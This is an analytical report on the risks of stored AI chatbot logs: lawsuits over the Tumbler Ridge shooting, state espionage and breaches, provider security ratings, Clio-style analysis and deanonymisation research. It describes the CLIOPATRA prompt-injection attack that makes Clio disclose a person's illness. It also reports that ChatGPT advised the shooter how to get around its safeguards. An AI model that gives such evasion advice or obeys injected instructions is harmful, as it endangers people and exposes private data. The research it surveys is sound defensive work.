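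In *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quotes, the legal scholar Ira Robbins objects that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people. A lawyer owes duties to the client, and a professional body can punish a lawyer who breaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable duty to someone who asks their chatbots about an eviction, and their consumer terms allow them to train on the question. Congress could impose such duties as a condition of the privilege, but the providers would then have to give up uses of the data they value.

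A broad privilege would also keep much more evidence out of court than existing privileges do, because people ask chatbots about far more than legal and medical matters. It would benefit providers as well as users, so Altman's proposal would have helped OpenAI too. Plaintiffs in the copyright and shooting cases use conversation logs to show what the provider's own model said, and a privilege could keep that evidence from them.

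These objections are persuasive against a privilege for all chats, but they do not rule out a narrower one. Congress could protect requests for legal or medical help, give the user sole control of the privilege, and exclude help with a future crime, as attorney-client privilege already does. Judges would still have to decide which parts of a long conversation qualify, and someone would have to read it first. Even then, the privilege would restrict only what courts can use. It would not make providers delete logs sooner or prevent thieves from copying them.

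### Tumbler Ridge

Doctors and therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality to protect other people. Several lawsuits now ask whether an AI provider has a similar duty.

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees considered telling the police but decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). She opened another account and kept using ChatGPT.

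On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and victims' families sued OpenAI in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Global News counted 37 claims (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia filed its own suit in September (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI never delivered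 safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and a less redacted version of its argument became public on 7 December. OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Law360) reports that OpenAI also said it could not have known that gunman's plans. That claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had discussed the shooter's account eight months before the attack. But published descriptions of the flagged chats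 mention violent scenarios and no named target, so even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn.

Both sides rely on the conversation logs. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT could have refused many requests and still answered a dangerous one.

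On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs under seal, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons and explosives. She refused to hide possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

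She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, but it gives other litigants an argument for demanding conversations directly from providers. Users' protection under the Act therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI argues for it, even when the company's own conduct is at issue.

### How liability for silence encourages reporting

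If the plaintiffs win, a provider that flags a dangerous user but doesn't report them could owe large damages. Reporting a harmless user costs it very little. As an invented example, suppose a mistaken report costs a provider $1,000 in staff time and lost business, while failing to report a real attacker costs it $100 million. A company that considers only its own costs should then report anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack (1,000 ÷ 100,000,000). For users just above that threshold, it would report nearly 100,000 harmless people for each attacker. The calculation leaves out the harm to a novelist or a depressed teenager who is visited by armed police, because the provider doesn't bear it.

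The same pressure encourages providers to scan more conversations and store them for longer. A provider needs to search conversations to find threats, and it has to keep some of those conversations to show a court that it acted reasonably. To stop a banned user from returning, it has to store details that identify the user and compare them with new accounts. OpenAI's recent referrals to the police are consistent with such a change, but without a comparable figure from before the shooting, it is unclear how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

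A provider's incentives depend on how the courts define the duty. If a provider is liable only for threats that its staff actually knew about, it could reduce its risk by looking at fewer conversations or by offering chats that it does not store. If it is also liable for threats it should have known about, looking at fewer conversations would not protect it, and scanning everything would be safer. A clear statutory threshold, such as a credible and imminent threat to identifiable people, would limit both incentives, but it would also miss some attackers, perhaps including Van Rootselaar.

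More scanning could also drive dangerous users elsewhere. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT repeatedly steered Van Rootselaar towards safer answers in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new model and would use other AI tools, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this in its own defence, but the behaviour is plausible. Someone who fears being reported to the police has an even stronger reason to leave, and could move to a provider that reports less or run a downloadable model on their own computer.

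## Foreign intelligence services and theft

A government can order providers in its own jurisdiction to hand over conversations. It can try to recruit employees of providers elsewhere, or have its hackers break in from abroad, where they run little risk of arrest.

### What a foreign service would look for

Intelligence officers recruiting sources look for people with a reason to agree, such as debt, a grievance at work or an affair they need to hide. Over a year, an official might ask a chatbot how to consolidate loans, how to appeal against a missed promotion and whether a divorce affects a security clearance. Anyone who read those chats would know whom to approach and what to offer.

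Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article about companion apps, warns that the apps could lead people with security clearances to leak information unwittingly. It suggests that these people may find the apps especially attractive because they are discouraged from discussing their work and its mental toll with friends or family. The article gives no example of a spy using such material. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned in 2023 that hackers could obtain the sensitive queries that chatbot developers store.

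Officials' questions can also show what a government is considering, as Trump's reported question to Grok about Maduro did. One question proves little, since the official may only be curious. But if forty people in a finance ministry asked about capital controls in the same week, a foreign service would have good reason to expect the government to impose them.

A foreign intelligence service that stole a ministry's chatbot logs could learn its fallback position in trade talks. If the ministry publicly insists on a tariff of 3% while its staff ask a chatbot how to defend a compromise at 8%, the other side can hold out for 8%.

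Researchers paste unpublished results and code into AI models, and their logs may record failed experiments that a published paper would leave out. These researchers include the providers' own, who use their models to help develop the next ones. Thieves can also use logs for further deception. Daniel Kelley, the ethical hacker interviewed by ITPro, said criminals with years of a company's prompts could imitate its employees and write flawless fraudulent emails.

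### The clearance files and Salt Typhoon

The closest precedent is the theft of US security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had been investigated themselves, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. The stolen records included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. In a related breach, intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. US officials suspected China, which denied responsibility.

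Applicants for a security clearance have to describe their debts, drug use, foreign contacts and some psychological treatment. The government collects this information to find out who might be vulnerable to blackmail, and a thief could use it to choose targets. After clearance files were stolen from the Office of Personnel Management, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the US embassy in Beijing. The files covered State Department staff but not the CIA's, so China could have identified possible CIA officers by looking for embassy employees who were missing from the files.

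A clearance file is more reliable than a conversation log because investigators check the answers. Everyone in the OPM files was also of some interest to a spy, while most of ChatGPT's 900 million users are not. But applicants fill in the clearance form only once every several years and know that the government will read it. A conversation log is more current, and the user may have written it without considering that anyone else might read it.

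The second precedent is the breach of American telecoms networks by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, which US officials disclosed in 2024. By the end of that year officials had counted at least nine breached networks. The intruders took call records, reportedly for over a million people, many of them around Washington. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, estimated that they had targeted the contents of calls and texts for fewer than 100 people. They apparently used the records to choose whose phones to listen to. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American victim organisations, and victims in 80 countries.

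The group also reached systems the companies maintain for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed that the group copied some information subject to law-enforcement requests. A foreign service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. AI providers keep comparable records, including lists of accounts governments have asked about and conversations classifiers have flagged. An intruder who reached those records would not have to search every account to find some of the most sensitive ones.

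### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels (SLs) for how well an AI developer can protect its model weights. At each higher level, the developer should probably be able to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | RAND's rough measure of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
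| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable services | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeats the newspaper's warning that misuse of the companies' systems could be catastrophic.

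*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company keeps some of its security controls secret so that attackers cannot plan around them (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Outside reviewers could therefore have rated the company too low because they didn't know about those controls, or too high because a company is at least as likely to keep quiet about its weaknesses.

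Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thinks they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These steps could slow the development of new models, so a company that took them alone might fall behind its rivals. Neuberger, who has since left the government, said the developers should "frankly be required to do a lot more", and a legal requirement would at least impose the delay on all of them.

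Anthropic applies safeguards called ASL-3 protections to its more capable models. According to ai.rud.is' summary of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such insiders or states.

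The exclusion covers more insiders than its wording suggests. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer could meet this definition without any special skill as a spy. Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, days before it first applied the standard. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, which may be one reason Rosen considers the level only partly met.

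The risk report also forecasts that defence will become harder. Developers keep adding data centres whose security varies, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. Both trends would affect conversation logs as well as model weights.

### Model weights and conversation logs

RAND's scale measures how well a developer protects its model weights, not its users' conversations. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 report likewise describes its security measures as protection for model weights. A developer could reach SL5 by isolating its weights and still keep users' chats in an ordinary database.

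The rating is still indirect evidence about logs, because a company that cannot protect its most valuable files from a state probably cannot protect its logs either. Anthropic uses hardware security keys, divided networks and monitoring for unusual behaviour, which make it harder to steal anything. But some of the controls depend on the large size of model weights, which logs don't share.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the company's model weights. A thief would have to copy a very large file slowly, which gives the company time to notice. The table shows how an invented limit of one megabyte per second would affect different thefts. It assumes that each person has 1,000 conversations of 6 kilobytes (about 1,000 words) each, and that a hypothetical model has one trillion weights of two bytes each.

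| Stolen data | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of one official | 6 megabytes | 6 seconds |
| Conversations of 300 officials and defence suppliers | 1.8 gigabytes | 30 minutes |
| Conversations of 10,000 people | 60 gigabytes | 17 hours |
| Weights of one large model | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| 50 billion conversations | 300 terabytes | 9.5 years |

The conversations of 10,000 well-chosen people would thus take up only 3% as much space as the model. Compression also shrinks ordinary text to about a third of its size, but shrinks weights much less. Stealing even a tenth of these logs would give the thief the conversations of 1,000 people, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is practically useless.

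If each of the 10,000 people had also uploaded 100 one-megabyte files, the total would exceed one terabyte, about half the size of the model. A thief short of time could skip the files and take only the text.

The last row is more reassuring because a limit on outgoing data could prevent anyone from copying all of a provider's stored conversations unnoticed, the worst case in the first section's calculation. The limit does much less against an intelligence service that knows whose conversations it wants. Salt Typhoon's interest in fewer than 100 people's calls suggests that intelligence services often have specific targets.

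A provider also cannot restrict conversations as tightly as model weights. Weights rarely need to leave the company, but the provider must constantly send out stored conversations because users expect to open their old chats at any time. It can limit how many users' accounts one employee or program can access, which would protect conversations better than a limit on the amount of data sent out.

Logs must also remain readable, because memory features draw on old conversations while the user waits for a reply. The provider's systems need to be able to decrypt those conversations within seconds. A company has to decrypt model weights too, but only on the machines that run the model, and it can require two people to approve any other access. Nobody could approve every use of memory by hand, so a provider can't lock away the chats that memory uses as it could an archive kept only for a court.

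Encryption may also weaken with time. According to Mehta, US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break certain encryption standards. AsiaOne reports that the National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat", though not an immediate and widespread one. An intelligence service could store encrypted conversations in the hope of reading them later. By then, a negotiating position would probably be worthless, but an official's affair or illness might still be useful for blackmail.

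Deleting logs sooner would leave less for a thief to take, but providers use stored conversations to detect misuse, including some thefts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that attackers have used business customers' stolen credentials, and that the company has difficulty detecting such attacks without monitoring traffic. According to ai.rud.is, these attacks were part of Anthropic's reason for keeping conversations with its strongest models for 30 days.

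Anthropic has since offered a compromise that lets business customers keep prompts and replies on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. An intruder who wanted the stored conversations of a hundred such customers would have to break into each customer's servers separately.

### Known breaches and exposures

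In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, the clearest known exposure of a major provider's logs. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories, secret keys and technical details of DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is not known whether anyone else had already copied the contents. China's intelligence agencies can ask DeepSeek for data under Chinese law, so the open database would have been more useful to other countries' services.

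OpenAI has had several incidents, with different consequences for users:

- In March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.
- In early 2023 an intruder entered an internal discussion forum and copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology. The company said the intruder did not reach customers' data. It told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times in 2024.
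- In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed web traffic for OpenAI. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of API customers. OpenAI said it contained no chats, prompts or passwords.

In September 2026 three researchers in India used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems. They work for Hacktron, a small security firm, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was a test and not a hostile theft. Still, a company at SL3 should be able to stop ten experts, and this team had only three people. The incident does not refute the rating, because breaking into some of a company's systems is easier than reaching its weights. But it supports the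 worry that the rating is a poor guide to the security of everything else.

A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The contractors had access for several weeks but took no model weights and reached no customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

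Thieves can also obtain conversations by stealing a user's password, without breaking into the provider. In June 2023 the security firm Group-IB reported that it had found ChatGPT logins from about 101,000 infected devices in data that criminals were trading. Each working login could have opened one person's chat history. These thefts may have exposed more conversations than any incident at OpenAI itself, although Group-IB counted logins, not the chats that criminals read.

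### Resellers of Claude

Some users lost control of their conversations because they reached Claude through an intermediary. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so people there often use unofficial proxy services that pass their requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven Chinese AI developers of using such services for illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's replies without permission.

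Some proxy service operators saved users' exchanges with Claude without telling them, then sold the transcripts to AI developers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes other cases in which developers secretly redirected their own users' requests to Claude and collected the replies. Both groups could copy the conversations without breaking into Anthropic because every prompt and reply passed through their own servers.

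Data also leaked from Chinese providers to an American one. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude. Some contained sensitive information from individuals, large multinational companies and "state-affiliated actors". These users may have chosen a Chinese provider to keep their data away from the United States, but US intelligence agencies could in principle demand it from Anthropic.

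Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has not published how many private users' conversations the resellers sold. The largest figure in its account, 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July 2026, counts attempts to copy Claude's reasoning, so it does not measure how many chats were stolen. Anthropic does not allege that an intelligence service bought the transcripts, but one could presumably buy them as easily as an AI developer could.

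### Attempts on people and governments

In October 2026, the security firm Proofpoint reported that China-linked hackers had posed as former US officials and an Anthropic employee to contact US researchers who work on AI policy, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). The researchers worked outside the AI companies, so a successful attack would not have given the hackers access to a provider's logs, but it could have exposed what the researchers knew about the companies and about planned regulation.

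The companies are preparing for attempts to infiltrate or compromise their staff. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own employees, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). He is presumed innocent, and the charge concerns eavesdropping, not users' conversations.

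On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspect China-linked hackers of using AI to break into several government agencies. The affected systems reportedly include sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used a tool called Artex, which can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next. China routinely denies such accusations, and the White House and FBI did not immediately comment, AsiaOne reports.

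If the suspicion is correct, hackers got into networks whose owners specialise in catching spies, and an AI provider should not assume that it would do better. Automation could also make RAND's levels out of date, because they rank attackers partly by how many experts they can assign to an operation and for how many months. If software does much of the experts' work, a criminal group with ten people might manage an operation that once needed a hundred, and a provider at SL3 could stop fewer groups than it could in 2024.

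### No publicly known theft by a state

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen conversation logs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another frontier provider. The resellers' sale of transcripts comes closest to a large-scale theft of private conversations, but the known buyers are companies.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. A service that steals logs to recruit spies or prepare for negotiations has good reason to keep the theft secret, unlike a criminal who demands a ransom. The intruders who took the clearance files were inside OPM's network for about eleven months before the agency discovered them. Salt Typhoon also went unnoticed for months in companies with large security teams.

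A provider that discovers a theft might not announce it either, as OpenAI's silence about the 2023 forum breach shows. US state laws generally require companies to notify people about the theft of particular kinds of data, such as social security numbers, and a chat about a trade negotiation may contain none of them. As a listed company, Anthropic must now also tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, although the attorney general can delay the announcement for national security reasons. The theft of a few hundred officials' conversations might greatly harm their governments but have little effect on the company's finances.

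## What AI analysis can extract from millions of conversations

The volume of stored conversations once gave users some protection because nobody had time to read them all. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read a million conversations of 750 words each. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a language model could summarise and sort the same number for about $500.

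Governments have begun to use AI for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes how Chinese intelligence work on religious affairs went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The Chinese government also used Claude to rate social media posts for political sensitivity and pick possible targets for what it called "control". A model could process stolen chatbot conversations in the same way.

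### How Clio works

Providers also hold far more conversations than their staff could read. In December 2024 Anthropic published a method for studying them, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. It has four main steps:

1. **Extract features.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details.
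2. **Group similar conversations.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts neighbouring answers into groups. A question about a Minecraft character, for example, joins others about developing video games.
3. **Describe each group.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in a group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
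4. **Withhold small or revealing groups.** Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations. Another model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private information.

Analysts see the surviving descriptions on a map of broad topics that open into narrower ones. They can learn that many people ask for help with dream interpretation without reading about any individual person's dream.

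To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

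The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. At each stage, a model rated whether the text could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the original conversations could, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. This is good evidence against accidental leaks, but the test didn't include anyone trying to cause a leak.

### Attacks and audits since 2024

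*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on Clio. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker opens several Claude accounts and submits chats that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with the person's real chat. Clio publishes only groups above a minimum size, which is supposed to hide individuals among other users. But if the minimum is 50, the attacker can reach it with 49 planted chats and the real one. Hidden instructions in the planted chats then tell the model to name the illness in the group's description.

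The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection and adding 100 invented medical chats as targets. With Claude models, the attacker got the illness right for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a published description named an illness, gave answers for 17% of the targets and was right every time.

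The attack succeeded less often on larger collections. When the cautious attacker knew five symptoms, it could extract the illness of 26% of the targets from a collection of 1,000 chats, but only 2% from a collection of 100,000.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only categories and totals. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly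 on law or money.

Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks of access to the results to try to break the privacy protections. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team could not identify any user, though it linked one group to a popular open-source program. Anthropic had told the team to assume the attacker was an outsider with only the published data. Annamalai and colleagues object that this assumption leaves out their attack, since a dishonest researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, could plant chats.

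Anthropic replies that an attacker would not know in advance when it will sample conversations. This is a strong defence for the pilot. If Anthropic drew its 250,000 conversations from 100 million (an invented figure), the target's chat would have a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker would have to plant nearly 20,000 chats to get 49 of them in. The defence would weaken if Anthropic analysed most of its conversations or if the sampling dates leaked. Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, Urania, which offers formal privacy guarantees, whereas Clio relies on models following instructions.

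### The same method without the privacy steps

All these tests concern what outsiders and ordinary analysts can learn from Clio's results. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio for investigations, according to Tamkin and colleagues, the company does not apply the minimum group sizes or remove descriptions that contain private information, and it can link the results to individual accounts.

Anthropic cannot ban a network of spammers without knowing which accounts belong to it. It has used Clio to find accounts that were mass-producing text to manipulate search engines, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 US elections, it searched conversations about politics and voting for misuse. Only a small number of staff can see these results, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting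 user data* promises results without identifiable private information, but only when Anthropic uses Clio for certain purposes.

A provider could therefore skip the privacy steps and use the first step alone to search for individuals. For every conversation, an analyst could ask whether the user works for a government and what that government is planning, then collect the accounts of users who do. At Anthropic's 2024 prices, asking one question about each of a billion conversations would cost about $450,000. It would cost much less if software first picked out accounts with government email addresses. There is no public evidence that a provider has run such a search.

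The results would at first contain many mistakes. Suppose 300 of a million accounts belong to officials, and the model finds them all but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 97% of the 10,300 names on the list would be wrong. If a second model had the same error rate but made its mistakes independently, it would cut the wrong names to about 100, and a few analysts could check the names that remained. In guidance to its research partners, Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer for every conversation even when nothing in it supports one, and that its descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". A search for disloyal officials would therefore probably flag some even if none were disloyal.

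### Inferring traits and identifying authors

A model can also infer things that users never stated. Someone who complains about a particular tram line and mentions a school exam has revealed their city and perhaps their age. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models make such inferences.

Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled by hand with eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), though some traits, such as sex, are much easier to guess than others. But GPT-4 is now a very old model, and Staab and colleagues found that anonymising the text first gave little protection.

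Finding someone's name is harder than guessing their age. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could do it. The test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the agent's answers could be checked. The researchers removed names, links and usernames, and gave the agent a summary of what was left. It correctly named 226 people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were not trying to hide their identities, so the success rate would presumably be lower for people who are.

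A smaller test by the same team used data closer to a de-identified conversation log. An AI had interviewed 125 scientists about their work, and Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named nine correctly and two wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches themselves, so these figures are uncertain. The scientists were also easy targets, because the agent could compare what they said with their published papers.

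Lermen and colleagues then tested how the number of possible matches affects the results, this time starting from a LinkedIn profile and looking for the same person's Hacker News account. With one in ten of its matches wrong, the method found the right account for 68% of people when searching 1,000 accounts and 55% when searching 89,000. They project 27% for 100 million accounts, but that is over a thousand times more accounts than the largest set they tested.

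The amount of text made a bigger difference. In a test that split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles, matching the profiles succeeded for 3% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. A provider that keeps a user's whole history together, even without a name, therefore takes a much larger risk than one that separates the chats.

The newest models can sometimes recognise a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews had never been public, but the model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

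Identifying people from their writing works only if their writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors, and of under 2% of texts by people it reported as unfamiliar. Rewriting a text with AI only partly disguised the author.

### What this means for de-identified logs

These methods matter for copies of conversations without names, such as the ones that human reviewers read. A court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million such ChatGPT conversations, partly because it trusted de-identification. A provider does not need these methods for its ordinary logs, because it already knows which account each conversation came from.

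None of the experiments used ordinary prompts, which are often shorter and plainer than a conference review, so their success rates do not apply directly to stored conversations. Most ChatGPT users have also published too little for a model to recognise their style. But senior officials, scientists and executives often have papers, speeches or interviews online, so de-identification gives the least protection to the people a foreign intelligence service is most likely to be interested in.

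Searching stolen conversations for officials and weapons engineers would not cost much. If a thief had 20 million de-identified conversations, a model could sort them for about $10,000 at Clio's 2024 prices and pick out, say, 10,000 that seemed to come from such people. An agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built could investigate those for another $10,000 to $40,000. If it did as well as it did with the scientists, it would produce about 2,700 correct names and 600 wrong ones. The thief would probably do worse, since a single chat about a spreadsheet reveals much less than an interview about someone's career. The wrong names could also do harm, because an intelligence service might act on them.

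### One user's memory profile

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its memory summary of him. Schneier reproduces much of it in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. The summary placed Willison in Half Moon Bay, California, based on conversations about local elections, restaurants and pelicans. It included his habit of checking claims against other sources and his recurring interest in AI's energy use. It also listed his phone model, the age of his account in weeks and the share of his recent messages with "good interaction quality" (25%).

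Some of this was wrong, such as the claim that Willison had been active on eight of the last seven days, but most of it was accurate. Willison used Claude more than ChatGPT, so OpenAI had built the profile from less than half of his AI use.

Nothing in the profile is a secret, but a provider looking for officials among its users could search one such profile per person instead of every conversation. Schneier expects these profiles to enable "a whole new world of intimate surveillance".

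### State secrets in the providers' own reports

OpenAI and Anthropic investigate accounts that they suspect of misuse, and some of those accounts belong to people who work for governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

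The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". These were internal documents about secret work, and OpenAI learned a great deal from them:

- About 300 people in the user's province worked on influence operations, and other provinces had similar teams.
- They had developed more than 100 tactics against critics of the government, including false complaints to get accounts suspended.
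- Operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States.
- In another case they forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account removed.

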